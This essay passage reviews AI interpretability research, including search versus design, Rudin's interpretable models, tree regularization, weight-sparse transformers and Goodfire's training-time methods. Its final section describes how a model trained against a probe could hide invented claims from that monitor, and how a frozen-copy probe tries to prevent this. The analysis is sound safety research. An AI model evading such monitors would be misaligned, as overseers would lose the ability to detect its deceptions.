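Christiano also doubted that Flint had described a single process that someone could automate. Factorization seemed to him to be one activity among many, and "design" a catch-all for something probably very complicated. If so, automating design may amount to solving the whole problem of AI. Flint admitted this was possible but replied that an automated designer only has to match machine learning, so it needs to design only the artifacts that search can already produce, not everything that people can design. He added that machine learning, described in general terms, also sounds like the whole AI problem, yet researchers have made steady progress on it one piece at a time.

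Flint's reply is good as a research strategy, since people can start with easy cases. But matching search is still hard, because it includes tasks such as recognizing cats in photographs. A reader of his essay gave a harder case, a network that turns pictures of horses into similar pictures of zebras. The reader suspected that good programmers would fail at this if they had a lecture on the method but no pictures, because the task takes more information about horses and zebras than a person can hold in mind. An automated designer could store all that information but might not be able to summarize it in stories that are both simple and accurate.

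Another objection was that people understand a new smartphone partly because it resembles earlier ones, and that Isaac Newton could have understood little from studying a pile of them. If an AI system designed something radically new, people would have no such resemblance to help them. Flint answered that Newton should also get the documentation, including all the background knowledge it relies on. Some people understand smartphones by the age of 30, so Newton could have learned the same material in less than 30 years. This shows that the knowledge is learnable, but years of study would be too slow if a machine produced a new design every week.

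In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah wrote that Flint's proposal seemed similar to existing schemes that keep a human in the loop. In those schemes, a person tells the AI system what they want and checks that things are going as expected, and a natural way to check is to have the system produce a story that the person can verify. Flint's proposal adds the requirement that the need for a good story should influence the artifact during construction. If the system produces the story only at the end for somebody to approve, Shah is right that the two approaches differ little. Conjecture's meta-system, which keeps a person in the loop, suggests how easily they merge. For Christiano, the distinction was instead whether the artifact works because of its story.

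### The car and the elephant

In *Cars and Elephants* (2022), the AI safety researcher David Krueger argued for building understandable systems from the start. His target was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithms a trained network has learned. In his analogy, someone who wants safe transport has a broken-down car and a healthy elephant. They could repair the car, or they could study the elephant until they can make it behave predictably. The elephant stands for a trained network, which works but was not assembled from parts anyone understood. The car stands for AI built from separate modules, explicit probabilities and formal proofs, an approach Krueger associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

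Krueger argued that if people can build highly capable AI that is interpretable and still competitive, there must be simple principles behind intelligent behavior. Decades of earlier AI research have already suggested many candidates, and he asked why it should be easier to find these principles inside a network than to build them in deliberately. If no such principles exist, he didn't expect interpretability research to produce safe, competitive systems either. He called the argument handwavy and said he had spent about an hour writing it. He also thought that networks probably don't work through simple, modular circuits.

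Wentworth replied that researchers have no broken-down car, only two toddlers in a car costume making engine noises. He said researchers know none of the mechanics, thermodynamics or chemistry that an engine requires, and study the elephant in the hope of learning them. This follows from his argument about labels, since a module called "planner" may be a planner in name only. Krueger answered that if the principles are missing, interpretability gets much harder too, because its tools would somehow have to teach them to us. He also doubted that learning those principles was the main reason people gave for doing interpretability research.

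Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, questioned a different step, arguing that people might be able to identify every important part of a network and explain how the parts combine, yet be unable to invent and assemble the parts themselves. There could be too many subtle details, and training may handle those better than human engineers do. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, a short follow-up by Krueger, describes the choice as one between engineering and reverse engineering, and in Nanda's view reverse engineering can be the easier of the two.

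Automating design would change this argument, because Nanda was comparing training with human engineers, and a machine might be able to manage far more details than they can. Automation would do less to answer Wentworth, since an automated designer, like a person building an engine, would still have to know what it was building.

### Machines that can afford to maintain rules

Christiano hoped that AI systems might become the designers, but he doubted that this would beat search. He thought the main obstacle might be working out how to build such a designer. He kept working on search, partly because he thought dangerous search was reasonably likely to be involved even if most AI came from design. He planned to switch only if search came to look hopeless.

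Coding agents might now be able to act as the automated designer. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Jiayi Weng, 2026) describes one example. Weng maintains EnvPool, a library for running game environments, and needed to check that the games were behaving correctly. Running a neural network for every check took too much compute, so he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write players using only ordinary code. Some of them scored about as well as trained networks, which surprised him.

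Weng concludes that many hand-written rules failed because maintaining them took more work than people could manage. A programmer adds a rule to fix one case, another case breaks, and she adds an exception. After enough exceptions, nobody dares to delete anything. Weng compares maintaining an expert system by hand to spinning thread before the Industrial Revolution, which one person could do but was overwhelming at scale. A coding agent can reread the failures, rewrite the rules and rerun the tests as often as necessary, so rules that were once temporary patches may be worth keeping for years.

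He calls this process heuristic learning. The agent maintains a programmatic policy, meaning readable code that chooses actions, along with the code that reads the state of the game, tests, recordings of past games, and notes on what has already failed. Weng hopes that this will help with forgetting. When a network learns a new task, training can overwrite the weights that an old task depended on. The agent can write a test for an old ability and rerun it after every change to the code. The code can still lose abilities, for instance when a new rule breaks an old case that no test covers.

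The maintenance explanation fits the expert systems, whose builders struggled to keep thousands of rules consistent. It fits Stockfish less well, because skilled developers had maintained its written evaluation for years and a new network still beat it. Cyc's staff also spent much of their effort finding out what to write, before they had anything to maintain. A coding agent can help with that too, because it has learned a great deal from text, but in that case easier maintenance is only part of the reason it succeeds.

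### Which parts of design the agent automates

Weng first asked the agent only for a strategy that solves Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The result was mediocre. He then asked the agent to run a complete cycle of experiments and improvements, whose steps fit Flint's two phases fairly well.

| Agent's step | Phase in Flint's model |
|---|---|
| Try actions and observe their effects | Construction, gathering evidence about the materials |
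| Write detectors for things such as the ball's position | Construction, with some factorization because each detector has a defined job |
| Write the policy and play full games | Construction |
| Record scores and videos, then look for the cause of failures | Construction, gathering evidence about the artifact |
| Edit the policy | Construction |
| Simplify the code and check that it still works | Factorization |

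This cycle differs from gradient descent because the agent looks for the cause of a failure, and a gradient contains no explanation of what went wrong. At one stage the Breakout player never missed the ball but had stopped scoring, because the ball kept following the same path. The agent examined the video and the last few dozen steps, worked out that something had to disturb the path, and added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim after a long spell without points. Flint had described his own debugging similarly, saying that he usually recognizes a general kind of mistake from a failed test and corrects both his code and his understanding of it.

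The Breakout program also provides some evidence of real factorization, because its code for locating the ball was separate from its code for deciding where to move. The program first read the ball's position from the game's memory. The agent later replaced that part with code that finds the ball in the screen image, and kept the method for deciding where to move. The separation wasn't perfect, since the new version scored much lower until the agent also changed when one of the movement rules applied.

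In a larger experiment on 57 Atari games, Weng told the agents to simplify their code after each new best score and to keep the simpler version only if it scored as well. This automates much of the labor of factorization, but the check covers only performance, so an agent could pass it with code that is shorter but harder to follow. Each agent also had to write a file giving its best score, the command to reproduce it, the approaches that had failed and its reason for stopping. Weng's summary of the instructions doesn't mention an explanation of how the program plays. He says that such policies can often be put into plain language, and an agent could presumably write the explanation if asked. But the experiment didn't require agents to produce artifact and story together, which is the central demand of Flint's proposal.

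Weng also chose the goal. Each game supplied a score, so the agents never had to discover what somebody wanted, which Flint had to do with his configuration file. Weng's work is closest to the second of Flint's three routes, automating the work of engineers, but it automates building and testing much more fully than explaining.

Weng sees limits to the method. Code that only grows will eventually become unmanageable, even for the agent that maintains it. He also can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard test of labeling photographs, by writing pure Python code without a neural network. This seriously limits Flint's reply to Christiano, because labeling photographs is the kind of task where automated design has to match search. Weng proposes combining code with neural networks. In a robot, small networks would recognize objects, readable code would handle rules, safety limits and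 recovery from mistakes, and a language model would revise the code and periodically learn from the data it produced. A person could then read and understand the robot's rules for avoiding a child, but would have to rely on testing to know whether the robot recognizes one.

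## The view that interpretable models already match black boxes

For many predictions, people have already put the relevant facts in a table, such as a borrower's missed payments or a defendant's prior arrests, so a machine doesn't have to recognize anything. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an interpretable model can often be as accurate as a black box on data like these. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. In her work on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not found a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box.

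Rudin uses search to find her models, as people do when they train neural networks, but she limits the search to models that a person can read. Her claim is therefore easier to test than Flint's proposal to replace search with design, because nobody has to automate an engineer's work first. What counts as readable depends on the field. For tabular data, a readable model usually uses few rules or features, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

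### Why an accurate model may also be simple

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that simple models usually predict less accurately than complex ones. He had also noticed that a single data set often allows many different models with about the same error, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this effect to argue that Breiman was wrong about simple models, because if many different models are almost equally good, some of them are probably simple.

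To make this precise, let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Let L(f) be the average loss of a model f on the training data, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest loss. For a small margin ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

If the best model gets 28% of cases wrong and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that gets at most 29% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class that belongs to the set.

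Suppose the class has 100,000 models and 1,000 of them are in the set, a ratio of 1%. Suppose also that a person could read 526 of the 100,000, scattered through the class at random. We would expect about five readable models in the set, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If the set held only ten models, the chance that it included a readable one would be about 5%.

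Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proved a theorem about this random case. With the figures above and 10,000 training cases, there is a 99% chance that some readable model has a training error at most about 2.6 points above the lowest error that any model in the class could achieve on new cases. One point is the margin, and the other 1.6 allow for chance variation in the training sample. However, the theorem defines the Rashomon set by errors on all possible cases, which nobody can observe, and real simple models are not drawn at random.

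Another result in the same paper doesn't assume random scattering. It requires every model in the Rashomon set to have a simple model within a small distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. It also requires models with similar outputs to have similar losses. If the set has room for several non-overlapping balls of radius δ, each ball contains at least one simple model.

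The theorems depend mainly on the requirement that every good complex model has a simple model that closely approximates it. Given that requirement, it is hardly surprising that a good simple model exists. The requirement is plausible for decision trees, since a shallow tree can often approximate a deeper one, but much less so for a network that classifies photographs. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. The theorems therefore give analysts a reason to look for a simple model but don't guarantee that they will find one. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and several co-authors suggest an easy test, which is to run several very different algorithms on the same data. If the algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

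### Noise in the outcomes

Whether someone will be arrested in the next two years depends partly on chance events, such as finding a job. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that such randomness explains why Rashomon sets are often large.

Part of the reason is that randomness in the outcomes narrows the gap between models. If chance flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ, a model's error rate goes from e to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. With ρ = 0.2, error rates of 5% and 10% become 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. The random variation in the better model's error rate, measured on 1,000 cases, also roughly doubles, from about 0.7 points to 1.3. This makes it harder to tell which model is better, and a complex model is more likely to fit the noise.

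Analysts who test their models on held-out data notice this and choose a simpler class, in which a larger fraction of the models is close to the best. Semenova and colleagues proved under certain assumptions that this fraction is larger for simpler classes of decision trees, and observed the same pattern in 19 data sets. They also added noise to four real data sets and let a standard procedure choose the depth of a decision tree. It chose shallower trees as the noise increased.

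By 2025 Rudin was limiting her claim to noisy outcomes. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, where the right answer hardly depends on chance. Whether a photograph contains a chair, for example, isn't a matter of luck. Simple models can also do well on data with little noise. Almost any method does well on a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the digits look so different from one another.

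The noise in an outcome also depends on what the table records. A loan default may look random to a lender who knows only the applicant's credit history, but less random to one who sees every purchase. Richer data could therefore give complex models an advantage they lack today.

The theory also explains why post-hoc explanations often fail where interpretable models succeed. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, point out that the Rashomon set can be tiny when a complicated function determines every label exactly. An analyst who fits a simple model to a black box's outputs is in this situation. A short rule list may predict arrests as well as the black box does but imitate it poorly.

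### How algorithms find simple models

Knowing that a good simple model probably exists doesn't tell anyone what it is. For models made of logical rules, Rudin looks for the f that minimizes

(1/n) × (number of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × size(f)

where n is the number of training cases and size(f) is the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

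This problem is hard because a rule is either in the list or not, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, and the number of combinations grows extremely fast. With 100 possible conditions, there are about 10²³ lists of ten rules. Older algorithms settle for a decent answer. For example, CART, which Breiman helped develop in 1984, builds a decision tree one split at a time and never looks for the best tree overall. Rudin says such methods may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

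CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, finds the best list and proves that no other list scores better, without having to examine them all. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the algorithm has found a list of three rules with an error rate of 34%, for a total of 0.37. No list with 37 or more rules can beat that, because the penalty for its length alone is at least 0.37. The algorithm can also reject a list from its first few rules. The first rule that applies to a person decides the prediction, so later rules can't undo earlier mistakes. If the first two rules already get 36% of all cases wrong, their total is 0.38, and the algorithm can discard every list that begins with them. CORELS produced the rule list for predicting arrests that Flint reproduces, and it took less than a minute on the data from Broward County, Florida. The list is the best only for those data, that value of λ and the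 conditions that people supplied.

Newer algorithms do the same for decision trees. One can list every sparse tree in the Rashomon set, and for the Florida data it produced the 1,365 best. A judge or criminologist could then reject a tree with an odd rule and pick another that is nearly as accurate. Another algorithm saves time by considering only the splits that a black-box model uses.

Scoring systems add up points for a few yes-or-no facts, and doctors have long written them by hand. The algorithm RiskSLIM chooses the points, using whole numbers from −10 to 10. With 20 facts, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ ways to assign the points. One of its models predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds points for earlier arrests, adds one point for being 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. The predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so someone with no points for earlier arrests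 has a predicted risk of 50% at age 22, 27% at 30 and 12% at 45.

A generalized additive model replaces the points with curves. If p is the probability of the outcome and x₁ to x_k are the features, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

where b is a constant. A person can plot each curve and see what a feature contributes. For example, the curve for age can fall steeply and then flatten, whereas logistic regression, the standard linear method, permits only a straight line. An additive model misses interactions, such as a debt that matters only for people with low incomes, unless the analyst adds functions of two features, which people can read as colored maps. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), these additions make the models substantially more accurate while keeping them interpretable, but predictions with more than two possible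 outcomes remain hard to read. With ten outcomes and 20 features, there could be 200 curves to study.

### Results on tables

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while the CORELS list uses only age, sex and the number of prior offenses. In Broward County, the CORELS list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. Using fewer factors also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If people enter each factor incorrectly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one error.

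However, experts designed COMPAS, and it is not a complex product of machine learning. Rudin says its documentation suggests that the model would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that a short list can match a long questionnaire, but not that it can match a large network. Other studies she cites are more relevant because they found that interpretable models were about as accurate as standard machine learning methods across many types of crime.

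A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO offers a better test. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues report how several kinds of model performed on the competition data, which have 23 features.

| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Random forest (averages many trees) | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
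| Boosted trees (each corrects the ones before) | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |

The two most accurate models are the interpretable ones. A decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy and took an algorithm 8.1 seconds to find. An additive model with 11 features reached 72.3% and took 3.15 seconds. On these data, interpretable models match black boxes trained on the same number of examples, and finding them takes very little computing.

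The results varied by about two points from one test sample to another, so the table can't show that the additive model is really better than the black boxes. It also can't rule out a small advantage for a black box that nobody tried. A bank might care about even a small advantage, since one percentage point means 10,000 more wrong decisions for every million applicants.

The models with similar accuracy also relied on different features. When the researchers scrambled a feature measuring the share of available credit people were using, the logistic regression's loss rose by 23%, but the two-layer additive model was unaffected. A rejected applicant could therefore get different reasons depending on which interpretable model was used. Each reason would accurately describe its model, but neither would necessarily explain why people fail to repay loans.

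Lenders had seen similar results long before. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the same company, told Breiman in 2001 that his scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception. Researchers in the field still disagree. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes a trade-off between logistic regression, which is easy to interpret, and more accurate black boxes such as boosted trees.

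The disagreement is partly about which interpretable model to use. *GAM(L)A* (2022) found that additive models predicted credit risk much better than linear models and about as well as random forests and boosted trees. This supports Rudin's view that Breiman saw a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because he compared black boxes with linear models and CART trees. But the paper also found that a plain additive model did worse than the black boxes at predicting Boston house prices, where interactions between features mattered more.

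Broader comparisons also favor interpretable models, but they don't show that these models always perform best. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of data sets, which leaves a gap of up to a tenth. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated interpretable models on tabular data and concluded that there is no strict trade-off. They consider additive models especially promising. A black box could still perform better on some data sets, as in the Boston case.

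Both black boxes and interpretable models have improved since the ones in the FICO table. Among black boxes, tabular foundation models such as TabPFN train on a great many artificial tables, and can then make predictions about a new table without further training. If Rudin is right about noise, these networks should predict arrests or loan defaults only slightly better than earlier models, and should improve more where the outcome depends on the features in a complicated but reliable way. For interpretable models, language models can now propose rules and features that no analyst had thought of.

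Comparisons on a fixed dataset may also underestimate interpretable models. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the engineers could read the models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Correcting these helped much more than changing the algorithm. This is an advantage of interpretable models, but a team could also use one to clean the data and then train a black box on the result.

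### Features that people haven't defined

In all these examples, the features were things people had already recognized and recorded. For instance, somebody decided that an event was an arrest and added it to the count. A photograph has no such features. Its raw inputs are the brightness values of pixels, and even a short list of rules such as "if pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.6" means nothing to anybody.

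Rudin thinks some interpretability is possible even here. She describes prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, the network might match the bird's head, throat and feathers to those of sparrows in the training images. It adds up the similarities, giving some more weight than others, and picks the species with the highest total. The network actually calculates its answer from these comparisons, and the early prototype networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

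As Flint notes in *Search versus design*, the early layers of a prototype network remain opaque. Those layers determine which patches count as similar, so a person can see that the network matched two throats, but not whether it did so because of the feathers or the color of the background. Even this partial view can expose a serious mistake. Rudin mentions a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images, which described the equipment, not the patient's lungs. A prototype network that made the same mistake could show doctors the patch containing the word.

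### Flint's two criticisms

Flint welcomed Rudin's work and agreed that interpretable models need not be less accurate. He thought the real trade-off was between interpretability and ease of implementation, since optimal rule lists need much cleverer algorithms than neural networks do. He thought each algorithm would have to be written only once, after which everyone could use it. That is true, but Rudin says interpretable models also require experts to define useful features and decide what interpretability means in their field. Many organizations have nobody trained to do this, and they would have to repeat much of the work for each new problem.

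Flint argues that simplicity is a weak proxy for comprehension, since a short definition can be hard to grasp. He suggests measuring a model by the length of its shortest description in concepts that a particular person already knows. By that standard, a doctor might find a model with 30 familiar medical terms easier than one with five unfamiliar ratios, but the size penalty in Rudin's formula would favor the model with five ratios. OVGU's *Research paper published in IJIM*, a notice from a German university, describes a user study that similarly found that an algorithm can be mathematically interpretable without being explainable to its users.

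His other criticism is that Rudin asks for too much simplicity, since people could also understand a complex model that came with an accurate manual. In the earlier example, a Rashomon set with ten members had a 5% chance of including one of the 526 readable models. If manuals made 20,000 of the 100,000 models understandable, the chance would rise to about 89%. This could extend Rudin's argument to problems with little noise, where good models are rare. But someone would have to write the manuals and make sure they were accurate, whereas a four-line rule list doesn't need a manual.

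## The view that training can be made to yield understandable models

Rudin accepts that large neural networks dominate vision and language. Some researchers would keep these networks but train them so that people can analyze how they work. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised this possibility in a reply to Flint's essay. Flint had favored building in understanding during training over adding explanations afterwards. Hubinger pointed out that developers can turn a tool for inspecting finished models into a way of building in understanding by making it part of the training objective.

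In its simplest form, training would then minimize

L(w) + λT(w)

where L is the usual loss, T is the tool's score for how hard the network is to understand, and λ sets how much performance the developers will give up for a better score. Nobody has a formula for whether a person can understand a network. T therefore has to measure something else, which the developers hope will go along with understanding.

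### Tree regularization

Wu, Hughes and colleagues tried an early version of this in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017), the medical work that disappointed Flint. Their T comes from a decision tree. During training, a program fits a tree to the network's current yes-or-no predictions and counts how many questions it takes, on average, to reach an answer. The penalty increases with that number.

Gradient descent can't use this count directly, because the procedure that builds the tree is not differentiable. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and used the gradient of that estimate. With this method, each pass through a set of speech recordings took a little less than twice as long as with a standard penalty.

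They also tested the method on records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and of more than 53,000 patients with HIV. The networks predicted noticeably better than decision trees trained directly on the data. When the trees imitating them were short, the networks also predicted better than networks trained with standard penalties.

A sepsis specialist who looked at two of the trees found the one for mechanical ventilation sensible, since it used only variables related to breathing. The one for deaths in hospital was stranger, giving a high risk to some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk to others whose organs were failing. This could be a fault in the network or only in the tree, and a doctor can't tell which from the tree alone, because the two don't always give the same prediction. Across the 12 outcomes that Wu and colleagues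 report, the share of predictions on which tree and network matched ranged from 81%, for deaths in hospital, to 93%.

*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) later used a separate tree for each of several contexts that people had defined beforehand. This helps where a single tree fits badly, but it doesn't answer Flint's criticism, because the trees still describe the network's outputs, not its interior. One of Flint's readers thought he would prefer a penalty on networks whose interiors don't divide into modules, and said the researcher Daniel Filan had unpublished ideas for one.

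### Networks with most of their connections removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) put the constraint inside the network in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Some layers, called attention layers, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and others process each token separately.

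In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each unit affects many others. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the units are hard to interpret because the network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts. This would be harder in a network with few connections.

After each ordinary training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They start with a dense network and gradually reduce the fraction of weights they keep over the first half of training. The sparsest models end up with about one weight in 1,000. They also keep only the largest quarter of the units' outputs at each stage.

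They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, a pruning program looks for the smallest part of the network that can still do it. The program removes a unit by freezing it at its average value, so that it no longer responds to the text. It keeps removing units as long as the loss stays at or below 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The remaining part is called a circuit, and its number of connections is the main measure of interpretability. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

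One task is to close quoted text in Python, where the closing quotation mark, single or double, must match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one unit becomes active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention layer then uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next.

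Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. If each open bracket counts as one, two of them give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with the rest of the network restored. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. These failures are good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict them before seeing them. The explanation also comes close to what Flint means by an accurate story, since a programmer who relied on it would know when to expect errors.

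However, the training does not produce these explanations. Gao and colleagues wrote them by hand. They chose three circuits because they looked simple, spent about a day on each, and only partly understood the third. At that rate, explaining 10,000 such behaviors would take one person about 40 working years.

### How the trade-off moves with size

When the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues improved both by widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights. A wider network has more places to put each connection and fewer connections per unit.

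This is encouraging for people who hope to combine interpretability with scale, but training on more text generally made the models' circuits larger, even as it improved their predictions. Developers usually spend extra computing power on both bigger networks and more text, and here only the bigger networks made the models easier to understand.

Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas large language models have billions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this limit. The tasks studied are also very small. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's forum post announcing the work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), asked how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few units. Gao and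 colleagues admit that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Whether the circuits belong to the model

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one, and on the third the advantage was weaker. Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but the program found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten units.

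Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". If the two people are always of opposite sex, a circuit can get the pronoun right by matching it to the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The two rules give different answers when both people are of the same sex. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must mostly have followed the first rule. But when Drori ran the pruning program 100 times on opposite-sex sentences alone, many of the circuits it found were small and readable but almost always wrong on same-sex sentences, which means they followed a different rule from the model.

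Drori blames the pruning program and says that the results reveal little about sparse training itself. He also replaced removed units with zeros. Gao and colleagues used averages, which he thinks may give more faithful circuits. In his models, though, using averages led to circuits of about 100 units for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit ruins the model's performance on the task, but they too say that their circuits fall short of the strictest tests. One commenter suggested removing subsets of the other units, chosen at random or to make the test harder, so that a circuit can't depend on their errors canceling out.

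*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids the problem of choosing a task by examining what a single weight does across all the text a model was trained on. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained, far more than in a dense model. Language models do much of this analysis automatically, according to the abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*. That could remove the need for a day of human work per circuit, provided the explanations are true and not just plausible. But explaining each weight is still a long way from explaining the whole model, just as anyone can understand the multiplications and additions in a neural network without understanding the network.

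### Sparse activity and named concepts

Developers can also limit how many units are active at once, without restricting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Its attention layers are ordinary. Each of its five other layers has 8,192 units, but only the eight most active can affect the result for any token.

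As a test of whether people could interpret the units, another language model read passages that activated a unit and described what the unit responded to. It then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate the unit. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for random guessing. One unit responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

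Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense unit mixed about 150 of the sparse ones, as one would expect from the superposition hypothesis.

The sparse model needed eight times as many units per layer as the dense model with the same loss. This overhead is much smaller than Gao and colleagues', but the method also explains less. Knowing that a unit responds to loud noises doesn't explain how the network recognizes them, since each unit can still have connections to everything before it. Korznikov and colleagues also found small circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 units were enough to give "eat" 95% of its usual probability. When they removed those units and kept the rest, "eat" still had about 20% of its usual probability, so the circuit doesn't fully explain the prediction.

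In both kinds of sparse model, people have to work out what the units mean after training. The company Guide Labs instead builds language models around human-readable concepts, so some of the meanings are set by design. This makes the labels easier to find, but Wentworth's question about labels still applies, because somebody has to check that a unit called "medical advice" responds to medical advice and nothing else. A fixed list of concepts also can't contain everything a model learns from text. The model must either do without the rest and perform worse, or represent it in unnamed units.

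### Choosing what a model learns from each example

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to control training as it happens. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, describes the programme. Engineers would still train the network by gradient descent rather than assemble it from parts, but they would inspect what it was about to learn from each example and decide what to keep.

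The essay illustrates this with a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would make the model better at arithmetic, but it would also make it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People or language models then label the features. Goodfire can compare the gradient with these features to estimate which ones training on an example would strengthen. For the pirate text, these included arithmetic, pirate talk, encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

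A developer could then choose to have the model learn the arithmetic without the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate features from the gradient doesn't work, because the examples still reward pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem by not working against gradient descent. Eventually, a language model with a written set of principles might choose what should be learned from each example.

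Goodfire argues that its programme is compatible with Sutton's lesson because it adds computation to a general method and doesn't write human knowledge into the network. This is fair for performance, but the programme offers less understanding than Flint wanted. It describes how an example will change a network but doesn't explain most of what the network learned in earlier training. Goodfire says that its present techniques mostly handle fairly simple behaviors, and that its labels for features may go out of date as training changes what the features mean.

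### Training against the measure

The main objection to Hubinger's suggestion is that training may improve T without making the network easier to understand. Training can improve T by making the network simpler or by making it complicated in a way that the tool misses, and gradient descent will tend to produce whichever change reduces performance less. If it produces the second, the network will still be opaque and the developers' tool will no longer work on it.

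The danger is clearest with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers and estimates whether, for example, the model is making something up. If developers penalize the model whenever the probe detects an invention, the model could learn to stop inventing things, but it could also learn to represent its inventions in a form the probe doesn't recognize. Goodfire agrees that simple versions of this method fail in this way.

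Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model while the copy processes text written by the model in training. Training can't alter the copy, so the model can avoid the penalty only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. Goodfire reports from its own experiments that this reduced invented claims, that the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe still worked on the trained model. The model might still learn to write invented claims that the probe doesn't detect through the frozen copy, and longer training or a more capable model would create more opportunity for this.

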